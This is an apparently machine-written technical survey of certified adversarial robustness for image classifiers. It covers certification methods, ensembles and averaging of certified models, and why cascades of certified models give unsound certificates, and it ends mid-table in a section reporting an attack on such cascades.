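# Ensembles and routing architectures for certified accuracy

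## What is certified accuracy, and why does it cost clean accuracy?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and researchers have known for more than a decade that changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make such a network return a different class. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. Many proposed defences withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against stronger ones. Researchers in certified robustness instead look for proofs, one input at a time, that no change up to a stated size can alter the network's answer. Networks that allow such proofs usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, and researchers have tried to recover some of that accuracy by combining several models.

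### Certificates and three kinds of accuracy

The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance between two pictures. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. An ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

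A network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is that score minus the score of a rival class. A classifier F is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x, and a certificate is a proof that this holds. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that being robust and being certifiable are separate properties. A network can be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to its decision boundary, but if its margins are small, the certified radii are too small to be useful.

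A certification procedure is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction can change within the radius. A sound procedure may still fail to certify some robust inputs, and most practical procedures do. A certificate also does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. If the classifier labels an image of a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees only that it will give the same label to every input within the radius.

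Ten imaginary test inputs, all at the same radius, show how the usual measures come apart.

| Inputs | Correct answer | Attack changes the answer | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 5 and 6 | yes | no | no |
| 7 and 8 | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | no | no | yes |
| 10 | no | yes | no |

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets right, here eight of ten, or 80%. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a particular attack, here 60%. Certified accuracy counts only inputs with both a correct answer and a certificate at the stated radius, here 40%. Input 9 doesn't count because its answer is wrong, even though it has a certificate. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%, because inputs 5 and 6 survived the attack but have no certificate. The attack may have been too weak to break them, or the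 proof method too weak to certify them.

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be very large. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods for certifiable networks, includes networks made by adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples generated during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one such network kept 72.41% accuracy under a strong attack with ℓ∞ radius 2/255. *CTBENCH* reports its certified accuracy as approximately zero, because the verifier, a program that searches for a proof of robustness, certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust on most of the images it classified correctly under attack, but there is no proof that it is.

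Certified accuracy is guaranteed to be a lower bound on robust accuracy only if both the certifier's theorem and its code are sound. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, although the model had adversarial examples within that distance.

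### Three ways of obtaining a certificate

Bound propagation computes guaranteed ranges for the network's outputs from the range of allowed inputs, layer by layer. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. Mao and colleagues use a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum then lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU output in [0, 2], and y in [0, 2], which proves that y is never negative. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, a box with centre c and half-width δ becomes a box with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|δ. If the lower limit of the margin over every rival class is above zero at the last layer, the input is certified. However, intervals discard the relations between numbers. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x −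 x in [−2, 2], although the true answer is always 0, and such errors accumulate with depth. Complete verifiers avoid this by splitting the problem into cases until each is settled, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the computation required grows very rapidly with network size. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) instead trained networks using interval bounds. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* reports that the intervals are weak for networks in general, but that with a suitable loss and training schedule the network adapts until they are tight.

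A second approach limits how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r can move the output by at most L·r. When the vector of scores moves by L·r in Euclidean length, the difference between two of its entries can move by at most √2·L·r, so the answer at x cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

margin / (√2·L),

with the margin taken over the closest rival. One ordinary evaluation of the network supplies the margin, which makes this the cheapest certificate of the three. L is the harder part. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound, but for an ordinary network that bound is so large that the radius all but vanishes. Designers therefore build each layer to have a constant of at most 1, often by keeping its weight matrix orthogonal, that is, a matrix that preserves lengths. Brau and colleagues compare the two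 cases on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 there, and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which by the formula takes a margin of only 0.34 or so. A large margin proves nothing until L is known, and an estimate of L that errs on the low side inflates every radius.

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. Take any base classifier f, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of the input, and ask which class f returns most often over all possible draws of the noise. That class is the answer of a new, smoothed classifier. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least pA and every other class with probability at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer is then constant within the ℓ2 radius

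R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. All the other classes together have probability at most 1 − pA, so one may put pB = 1 − pA, and the formula collapses to the one-sided form R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), valid when pA is above one half. With σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

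The proof for two classes considers an input x shifted by δ. Among all base classifiers that return the top class with probability pA around x, the one that does worst after the shift is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to δ. It returns the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). Because this classifier could exist, the probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius. Smoothing is also a Lipschitz argument, since Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base network.

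Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that classifies many noisy copies of the input and uses the vote counts to bound the probabilities with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard confidence interval for proportions. The radius then holds with confidence 1 − α, and if the votes are too close to decide, the classifier abstains. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that α is typically 0.1% and that sampling is so slow that researchers usually test on about 1% of the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The finite sample also caps the radius. With 100,000 copies and α at 0.1%, even a unanimous vote only shows that pA is at least 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ.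 Because every input gets its own radius, papers on smoothing often report the average certified radius (ACR), the mean over all test inputs, with wrong or uncertified predictions counted as zero.

### Where the clean accuracy goes

In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, an ordinary seven-layer convolutional network classifies 91.27% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The same architecture, trained by the method with the highest certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, has a clean accuracy of 78.82% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%. At radius 8/255, that method gives a clean accuracy of 54.28% and a certified accuracy of 35.41%.

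Most of the loss in clean accuracy at a radius of 2/255 seems to come from making the robustness provable, though part of it comes from robustness itself. The adversarially trained network mentioned above, with the same architecture and radius, classifies 88.67% of clean images correctly. That is 2.6 points below the ordinary network, while the certifiable network is 12.45 points below it. The adversarially trained network is also more accurate than the certifiable one under attack (72.41% against 67.69%). This split of the loss is rough, since the attacks on the two networks were not identical.

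The mechanism is clearest for bound propagation. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss anywhere in the ball. This bound overestimates the true worst loss, so training penalises behaviour that is merely hard to bound, even where no adversarial example exists. It pushes the weights towards functions on which intervals stay narrow, and such functions fit the data less well. Tighter bounds tend to give worse networks, which Mao and colleagues, citing earlier findings, attribute to a loss that is less smooth and harder to optimise. Reducing the pressure to keep intervals narrow, however, has helped. The leading methods either apply the intervals to a small box inside the ball, around a point that an attack has found (SABR), or mix the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples (MTL-IBP, the source of the figures above). Neither loss is a true upper bound any more,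 but the certificates are still sound because a sound verifier computes them afterwards.

With Lipschitz networks, the loss of accuracy has more to do with capacity, because a network whose scores can only change slowly has less freedom to separate similar pictures. Hu, Leino and colleagues observe that the best models of this kind underfit, and that one earlier architecture stopped improving with size before it could memorise the CIFAR-10 training set. Larger networks do seem to reduce this part of the loss. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255, with 512 million parameters and extra training images from a generative model. These results are not directly comparable with the seven-layer figures, because the norm is different and the network is far larger.

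In randomized smoothing, the noise level σ controls the trade-off between certified radius and clean accuracy. Raising σ scales up the certified radius for a given level of confidence in the top class, but it also removes the detail the base network uses to tell classes apart. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

All three approaches have settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, so a published pair of numbers is one point on a curve. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used automated search to trace these curves for the interval-based methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. For the seven-layer network at radius 2/255, they found a setting of SABR with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. That is about three points more clean accuracy than the benchmark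 result, with almost the same certified accuracy. They tuned on the test set, as is common in the field, and showed that tuning on separate validation data gives worse curves. Published figures, including theirs, are therefore somewhat inflated.

A single network makes the same trade-off between certified and clean accuracy on every input, so it gives up clean accuracy even on the many inputs it will never certify. One response is to combine several certifiable models in an ensemble. The members vote, average their scores or answer in turn, and the aim is to certify more correct answers than any member does alone. Mao and colleagues found that certifiable models make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much an ensemble can gain. The other response, which Horváth and colleagues applied to smoothing, is to use a router that sends each input either to a certifiable network or to an accurate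 network without certificates. In both designs the proof has to cover the combined system, because a small change to the input may also change which model answers.

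## When is a vote or an average of certified models itself certified, and what does it gain?

Suppose five certifiable networks classify the same picture and four of them return class A. Some of the five are certified at radius ε, but each certificate covers only one network. To certify the ensemble's answer, we must show that no single perturbation within ε can change enough members' outputs to overturn it. How much we can prove depends on whether the proof uses only the members' labels and certificates, their scores as well, or bounds computed from the networks' weights. All the certificates in this section are deterministic, so they hold with certainty rather than with a stated confidence.

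### Voting

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, give a rule for certifying a weighted vote. Each member has a fixed weight, the weights add up to 1, and the ensemble returns the class with the largest total weight. Let C(A) be the weight of the members that vote for A and hold a certificate, C(j) the same for a rival class j, and U the weight of all members without a certificate, whatever they vote for. The ensemble certifies A if, for every rival j,

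C(A) > U + C(j).

The rule is sound. At any input x′ within ε of x, the members counted in C(A) still vote for A, so A receives at least C(A) votes. A vote for a rival class j at x′ can only come from a member that was certified for j at x or had no certificate there. Class j therefore receives at most U + C(j) votes, which is less than C(A). This holds for every rival and every x′ in the ball, so the ensemble returns A throughout. The proof assumes only that the members' certificates are sound and cover the same ball, so one member could be a Lipschitz network and another an ordinary network with a bound-propagation verifier.

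Suppose an ensemble has five members with one vote each. If three hold certificates for A, one holds a certificate for B and one has no certificate, the test against B is 3 > 1 + 1, and the ensemble certifies A. Even if the uncertified member votes for B, A wins three votes to two. Suppose instead that two members hold certificates for A, two more vote for A without a certificate, and the fifth holds a certificate for B. Four of the five vote for A, but the test is 2 > 2 + 1, which fails. A perturbation that moved both uncertified members to B would give B a majority. Such a perturbation may not exist, but the labels and certificates cannot rule it out, so no sound rule based on them alone could certify this input.

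Mangal and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that voting can raise certified accuracy. Three members each have a certified accuracy of 50% on the same 100 test inputs. The first is correct and certified on inputs 1 to 50, the second on inputs 26 to 75, and the third on inputs 1 to 25 and 51 to 75. Each of the first 75 inputs then has two certified correct votes out of three, which passes the test, so the ensemble has a certified accuracy of 75%.

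With equal votes, three such members can certify at most 75 of 100 inputs correctly. One certified correct vote is never enough, because the other two members always put at least one vote on the right-hand side of the test, whether they lack certificates or hold them for wrong classes. Each input the ensemble certifies correctly therefore needs at least two certified correct votes, and the members have only 3 × 50 = 150 between them. (Unequal weights can beat this limit only on inputs where two members hold certificates for two different wrong classes.) The ensemble can also do worse than its members. If all three succeed on the same 25 inputs, and each succeeds alone on 25 others, its certified accuracy is only 25%.

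Real networks have not come close to the ceiling. Mangal and colleagues first built voting ensembles from networks that Wong and colleagues had released in 2018 after training them in sequence, each on the images that the earlier networks could not certify. Mangal and colleagues then trained three networks of their own for each setting, independently and on the full training set, varying only the random seed. They tried both equal votes and weights learned by maximising a smooth substitute for certified accuracy. The table gives certified accuracy for the smaller of their architectures.

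| Data and radius | Members | Best single network | Equal votes | Learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | in sequence | 56.21% | 11.48% | 56.21% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | independent | 56.21% | 55.24% | 56.21% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | in sequence | 46.43% | 18.58% | 46.43% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | independent | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | in sequence | 46.05% | 11.47% | 46.05% |
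| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | independent | 46.05% | 37.07% | 42.12% |

Neither kind of vote beat the certified accuracy of the best single network in any of the paper's 23 ensembles. The networks trained in sequence certify almost entirely different images. The learned weights usually gave one network more than 99% of the vote, so the ensemble reproduced that network's results. The independent networks have the opposite problem, since they are so alike that they mostly certify the same images. Equal votes raised their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (from 60.86% to 62.79% in the ℓ∞ case) but lowered their certified accuracy.

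Four of Mangal and colleagues' ensembles did worse than their best member, although they argue that learned weights do no worse. In the ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 ensemble of independent networks, the learning procedure put about 96% of the weight on one member, which was evidently not the best one. They suggest that members trained specifically to balance diversity against overlap might do better, and leave that to future work.

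### Averaging the scores

A vote counts a barely certified member the same as one whose margin is far larger than necessary, while averaging the members' scores takes the size of the margins into account. Let m(k) be member k's margin over a rival, and let L(k) be the Lipschitz constant of that margin, so that the member's certified radius is m(k)/L(k). (The earlier formula had a factor of √2 because it used the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector.) With weights α(k) that add up to 1, the ensemble's margin is Σα(k)m(k). Its Lipschitz constant is at most Σα(k)L(k), because a step of length r changes each member's margin by at most L(k)·r.

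If there are only two classes, there is one rival, and the ensemble's certified radius is

Σα(k)m(k) / Σα(k)L(k) = Σβ(k)·m(k)/L(k), where β(k) = α(k)L(k) / Σα(i)L(i).

The β(k) are positive and add up to 1, so this is a weighted mean of the members' own radii. On any one input, the average therefore never certifies a larger radius than the best member does. A member that scores the other class higher has a negative margin, which lowers the mean.

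An average can have a higher certified accuracy than any of its members, because the best member may differ from one input to the next. Suppose two members with Lipschitz constant 1 both classify two test inputs correctly. The first has margins of 3 and 0.2 on these inputs, and the second has margins of 0.2 and 3. At radius 1, each member certifies one of the two inputs. The average has a margin of 1.6 on both, so it certifies both. A vote would certify neither, since only one of the two members certifies each input.

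With three classes, the average can certify a larger radius than any member even on a single input. Let two members with Lipschitz constant 1 both predict A. The first has a margin of 1 over B and 3 over C, and the second has a margin of 3 over B and 1 over C. Each certifies a radius of 1, limited by its runner-up. Their average has a margin of 2 over both B and C, so it certifies a radius of 2. The average gains because the members have different runners-up. If B were the runner-up for both, the ensemble's radius would be at most the weighted mean from the two-class formula, which cannot exceed the larger of the members' radii.

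Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, work out how far this can go. They prove that when all members have the same top class and the same runner-up, and each member has one smoothness bound for all its classes, the ensemble certifies no perturbation that lies outside every member's certificate. They expect this to be a common situation for small ensembles whose members had similar training. For members with different runners-up, they give an upper limit on the gain. If the scores are probabilities, K is the number of classes and r is the largest margin of any member over its runner-up, the ensemble's margin is at most

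r + (1 − r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

With two classes, the last two terms cancel and there is no gain. With ten classes, the ensemble could raise a best margin of 0.2 to about 0.56, but a best margin of 0.8 only to about 0.89. When all members are equally smooth, the same limits apply to the radius. An ensemble of already robust members therefore has little to gain. Reaching the limit also takes unusual members. Petrov and colleagues derive sufficient conditions in which each member gives a low score to the other's runner-up and has almost no confidence in the remaining classes.

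Averaging can also weaken certified robustness. If two members disagree about the top class, some choice of weights makes their scores cancel exactly. The input then lies on the ensemble's decision boundary, and the certified radius is zero however robust the members are. Petrov and colleagues show that an ensemble whose members all return the same class is at least as robust as its least robust member. But the ensemble then returns that class too, so it corrects no mistakes. It could improve accuracy only on inputs where its members disagree, and its certificate is least secure on those inputs.

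To see how often each case occurs, Petrov and colleagues drew 1,000 ensembles of two to four members with random probabilities as scores. With equal weights, only a handful had a larger margin than their best member, and about half had a smaller margin than their worst. These proportions may be too pessimistic, because random scores probably disagree about the top class far more often than trained networks do. But in every ensemble of trained networks they tested, the ensemble's certificate was smaller than those of its members on more than half of the inputs. They add that their theory covers only certificates derived from smoothness, and that other verifiers might certify more.

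Li, Xin and Zhang (2021), in *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model*, tested averaging on ℓ∞-distance nets. Each neuron in these nets outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input vector and a stored weight vector, plus a constant. By the triangle inequality, the output can't change by more than the input does, so a stack of these layers has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, and so does any average of such stacks. They also kept an exponential moving average of a network's weights during training and used the averaged weights for testing. This still gives a single network, and it raised certified accuracy only slightly, from 92.92% to 93.14% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and from 35.17% to 35.42% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

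Averaging the scores of ten small networks seemed to help much more. Certified accuracy rose from 67.39% to 73.43% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) at radius 0.1, and from 29.54% to 33.42% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. However, the same table lists the CIFAR-10 ensemble's accuracy under attack as only 31.38%, which is below its certified accuracy. This is impossible if the certificates are sound, so either at least one of the two numbers is wrong or they come from different images. The single small network on MNIST has the same problem.

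Ensembles of five large networks did not improve certified accuracy. On MNIST, a single large network with weight averaging had a certified accuracy of 93.14%, and five of them together had 92.77%. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 79.01% and 78.47%. This fits the theory of Petrov and colleagues, in which weak members have more to gain than strong ones. On CIFAR-10, one large network also had higher certified accuracy than ten small ones together (35.42% against 33.42%), but it had about 17 times as many parameters as the ten combined.

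### Bounding the members together

The two-class result above limits what one can prove from the members' separate Lipschitz constants, but the ensemble may be more robust than that. Suppose there are two classes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can move by up to ε from zero. Let the first member's margin be 1 + x₁ + x₂ and the second's 1 + x₁ − x₂. Each margin can fall to 1 − 2ε, so each member is robust up to a radius of 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. Averaging these two worst cases gives 1 − 2ε again, but no single perturbation can cause both, because they need opposite changes to x₂. The average margin is 1 + x₁, which falls only to 1 − ε, so the ensemble is robust up to a radius of 1.

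Petrov and colleagues capture this by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the set S of all gradients that a function can have. A gradient lists how fast the function changes with each input value, so it has a direction as well as a size. Over a perturbation δ, an S-Lipschitz function can rise by at most

ρ(δ) = the largest value of c·δ over all c in S.

Let S be the set of gradients of a rival's score minus the winner's score. The certificate then covers every δ for which, for each rival, ρ(δ) is at most the winner's margin over that rival. If S consists of all vectors of length at most L, measured in the dual of the perturbation norm, this becomes the familiar condition L·‖δ‖ ≤ margin. For an ensemble, the weighted sum of the members' ρ(δ) must be at most the weighted margin.

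In the example, this certifies every perturbation that lowers x₁ by no more than 1. Of these, the first member certifies those that don't lower x₂, and the second certifies those that don't raise it. At least one member therefore already certifies each of these perturbations, as the theorem about shared runners-up requires. But the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 fits inside the union of the two certificates, although it fits inside neither one alone. Averaging can thus increase the certified radius even with two classes, if the members are weak in different directions and the proof tracks those directions. If all the certificates are balls in the same norm, their union is the largest ball, so averaging doesn't increase the radius.

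In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) apply a joint bound to whole networks. They place the members side by side and add a linear layer that averages their scores, which turns the ensemble into one wide network that an existing verifier can handle. They compare this average with two kinds of vote. The ensemble returns a class only if all members agree on it (unanimity) or only if more than half do (majority), and otherwise refuses to answer.

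They count a refusal as safe. A unanimity ensemble is robust in their sense if no perturbation within ε makes all members predict the same wrong class. One member with a certificate for the correct class guarantees this, because its prediction stays correct under every such perturbation. But this is weaker than a certificate as defined earlier, since an attacker may still be able to force a refusal by changing another member's answer. If the ensemble always had to answer, one member's certificate would not be enough, which is the problem with cascades.

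Jonas and Evans also prove that a certificate for the average implies robustness under unanimity. If the average score of the correct class is above that of class j at some x′, at least one member must score the correct class above j, so the members can't all return j. The average can have a certificate on an input where no member has one. A member can also have a certificate where the average has none, because one member's certificate doesn't bound how far the others can lower the average.

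The ensemble members in the MNIST experiments were specialists. Each learned to be robust only on images of certain digits, such as the even ones, but still classified all ten digits. The radius was 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Members | Certified, unanimity | Refusals on clean images | Certified, average | Clean error, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network, robust on all digits | – | – | 72.7% | 5.0% |
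| Two (even and odd digits) | 74.7% | 5.0% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Two (similar-looking digits together) | 77.3% | 6.0% | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Five (two digits each) | 84.1% | 8.1% | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten (one digit each) | 85.4% | 9.7% | 85.6% | 1.5% |

The first row shows the single network for comparison. Averaging did slightly better than unanimity in every ensemble and never abstained. With ten members, unanimity gave a wrong answer on only 0.1% of clean images but abstained on almost a tenth of them.

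Majority voting with five members certified almost nothing because only one member learned to be robust on any given digit. Jonas and Evans certify a majority only if at least three of the five members are individually robust on an image. One representative member was certified on 16.7% of all test images. If the others were similar, each image had fewer than one certified member on average.

The gain from 72.7% to 85.6% is large, but the starting point was weak. In experiments by Mangal and colleagues, a single small network trained with a method from the same family has a certified accuracy of 95.54% on MNIST at the same radius. Specialisation may have made up for poor training of Jonas and Evans's single network. They also did not compare their ten networks with one network of the same total size. Other ways of dividing the work were much less successful. Their ensemble with one member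 trained to resist changes into even digits and another trained to resist changes into odd digits certified only 35.6% of the images.

Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, choose the weights so as to make the joint bound as strong as possible. Their method, RobBoost, starts from a form of bound propagation that gives a linear function below each member's margin. For member k and a given rival, the margin at x + δ is at least c(k) + a(k)·δ throughout the ball, where c(k) is a number and a(k) holds one sensitivity per pixel. For an ℓ∞ ball, the lowest value of this function is c(k) − ε‖a(k)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. RobBoost first adds up the linear functions and then takes the worst case once, for the whole ensemble:

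ensemble margin ≥ Σα(k)c(k) − ε‖Σα(k)a(k)‖₁.

When two members react to a pixel in opposite directions, their sensitivities partly cancel before the absolute values are taken, so this bound is never weaker than the weighted sum of the members' separate bounds. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would change neither its answers nor its robustness but would let it dominate the average, so Zhang and colleagues first rescale the members' scores to a similar size. They then adjust one weight at a time to reduce a penalty on every bound below 1, summed over the training images and all rival classes.

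To save time, they leave out of this optimisation the cases where every member's own bound is negative, reasoning that no ensemble could help there. But in the two-input example with ε = 0.8, both members have a bound of −0.6 and the joint bound is +0.2, so an ensemble can help in such cases. The shortcut doesn't make the final certificates unsound, but the choice of weights ignores cases where cancellation might have helped most.

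Zhang and colleagues tested RobBoost on 12 small networks for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, with different architectures, and compared its optimised weights with equal weights. They report verified error, which is converted here to certified accuracy by subtracting it from 100%. The optimised weights raised certified accuracy from 61.40% to 63.39% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and from 48.32% to 50.49% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but only from 25.50% to 25.73% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 61.72% to 65.23%. All the clean figures are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that they were measured on 256 test images, in which case this gain is a difference of nine images.

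A smaller experiment tests whether the ensemble beats its own best member, which these comparisons don't show. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks of one architecture, each on a random 80% of the pixels. On MNIST at radius 0.3, certified accuracy was 57.02% for the best member, 56.06% for the ensemble with equal weights and 57.16% for RobBoost. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it was 45.27% for the best member and 46.39% for both ensembles. The joint bound thus raised certified accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on MNIST, and the ensemble used five times the computation of a single network.

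Training the members for their role in the ensemble worked better on MNIST. A second version of RobBoost trains each new network to raise the joint bound of the ensemble so far, including itself, while the earlier networks stay fixed. Certified accuracy rose from 60.2% with one network to 65.4% with the ensemble on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 48.82% to 50.45% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The first two or three networks brought most of the improvement.

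Better training of single networks has since brought much larger gains. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, RobBoost's best ensemble has a certified accuracy of 50.49%, while the best single network in the later benchmark by Mao and colleagues has 64.41%. The benchmark also uses a stronger verifier, which may account for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used small, lightly tuned networks in their ensembles, so their results don't show how much a joint bound would add to an ensemble of today's best networks.

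## Why does answering with the first model that certifies fail?

A sound equal vote of three members cannot use a certificate that only one member provides. A cascade tries its members in a fixed order and returns the answer and certificate of the first one that certifies the input, so it seems to avoid this loss. Three members with a certified accuracy of 50% each could appear to reach 100% in a cascade, compared with at most 75% in an equal vote.

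### The cascade and its apparent gains

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) proposed cascades in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* because certified training had made their networks too simple. Such training minimises a bound that acts as a penalty on the weights. They found that this penalty pushed many filters to zero, so even large networks left much of their capacity unused.

They therefore trained several networks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, if no network certifies the input, the algorithm reports that there is no certificate.

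The results looked like a large improvement. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 53.89% for a single residual network to 63.59% for a cascade (accuracies here are converted from the errors the paper reports). On MNIST at ℓ2 radius 1.58, it rose from 43.52% to 75.58% for a small network. Clean accuracy usually fell, in these cases from 68.28% to 64.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.14% to 80.43% on MNIST. Wong and colleagues expected this because a cascade tends to make clean and certified accuracy equal. Both were 60.65% in their small CIFAR-10 cascade at 2/255, so every correct answer came with a certificate.

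### Two true certificates, one false conclusion

Mangal and colleagues proved that these certificates are unsound for the cascade, even when every member's own certifier is sound. Their counterexample uses only two members and two nearby inputs. For example, let the inputs be points on a line and the radius be 1. The first member returns "dog" above −0.5 and "cat" below it. The second returns "cat" below 1.2 and "dog" above it. A member can certify any input that is more than 1 away from its decision boundary.

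| Input | First member | Second member | Cascade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | dog, no certificate (boundary 0.5 away) | cat, certificate (boundary 1.2 away) | cat, certificate |
| 0.8 | dog, certificate (boundary 1.3 away) | cat, no certificate (boundary 0.4 away) | dog, certificate |

All the members' certificates in the table are true. The second member returns "cat" everywhere within 1 of the input 0, including at 0.8. But at 0.8 the cascade uses the first member, which has a certificate there and comes earlier in the order. The cascade therefore certifies "cat" at 0 and "dog" at 0.8, although the two inputs are less than 1 apart. If the picture is really a cat, input 0 counts towards the cascade's certified accuracy even though an attacker can change the answer to "dog".

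A certificate for a combined system therefore has to cover the choice of model, including any choice made by a router, as well as the model chosen. The simplest way is to prove that the choice stays the same over the whole ball. Otherwise, every model that could be chosen somewhere in the ball has to give the same answer there. The sound voting rule avoids the problem because it counts every uncertified vote against the winner instead of picking one member.

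The counterexample depends on a mistake by the first member. Its certificate at 0.8 covers the input 0, so it must return "dog" at 0 too, but without a certificate. In any cascade, a member certified for some class at x′ returns that class at every x within the radius of x′. A cascade that refuses to answer when no member certifies can therefore only return classes that at least one member returns at the original input. If all members agree on the original input, an attacker can force a refusal but not a different class.

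In Mangal and colleagues' slightly different definition of the cascade, the last member answers if no member has a certificate. This allows a second attack, which removes all the certificates and then changes the last member's uncertified answer.

### Attacking the cascade

Their attack, CasA, looks for both kinds of failure. It first records the cascade's answer y at the original input and lists the members that return a different answer there, plus the last member. It skips the other members because a member that returns y at the original input can't become certified for another class within the ball. The last member is always listed because it can answer without a certificate. For each listed member before the last, the attack searches for a perturbation that makes this member certified while all earlier members lose their certificates. For the last member, the perturbation only has to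 change the answer while the earlier members are uncertified.

The search follows gradients for 100 steps. Running the certifier at every step would be slow, so Mangal and colleagues replaced it with a faster substitute based on the members' scores. The attack raises the target member's score for its own class and pushes each earlier member's class scores towards equality, because certification usually fails when the margin between them is small. On one MNIST cascade, the substitute cut the time for a batch of 32 images from 4.34 minutes to 0.06 minutes. It also made the attack slightly weaker, as 7.67% of images survived instead of 4.93%.

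They attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues released, which have two to seven members each. The released models' figures differ somewhat from those in the 2018 paper. In the table, "claimed" is the cascade's certified accuracy under its unsound rule, and "claims broken" is the share of those certified correct answers that the attack changed.

| Data and radius | Network | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Claims broken | Cascade, under attack |
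| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | small, exact training | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | small | 94.94% | 96.07% | 81.93% | 17.51% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | large | 95.55% | 96.27% | 86.37% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | small | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | large | 58.02% | 65.50% | 85.27% | 9.65% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | small, exact training | 43.52% | 75.58% | 44.72% | 43.46% |
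| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | small | 43.34% | 74.66% | 40.93% | 45.73% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | large | 43.96% | 74.50% | 51.95% | 35.81% |
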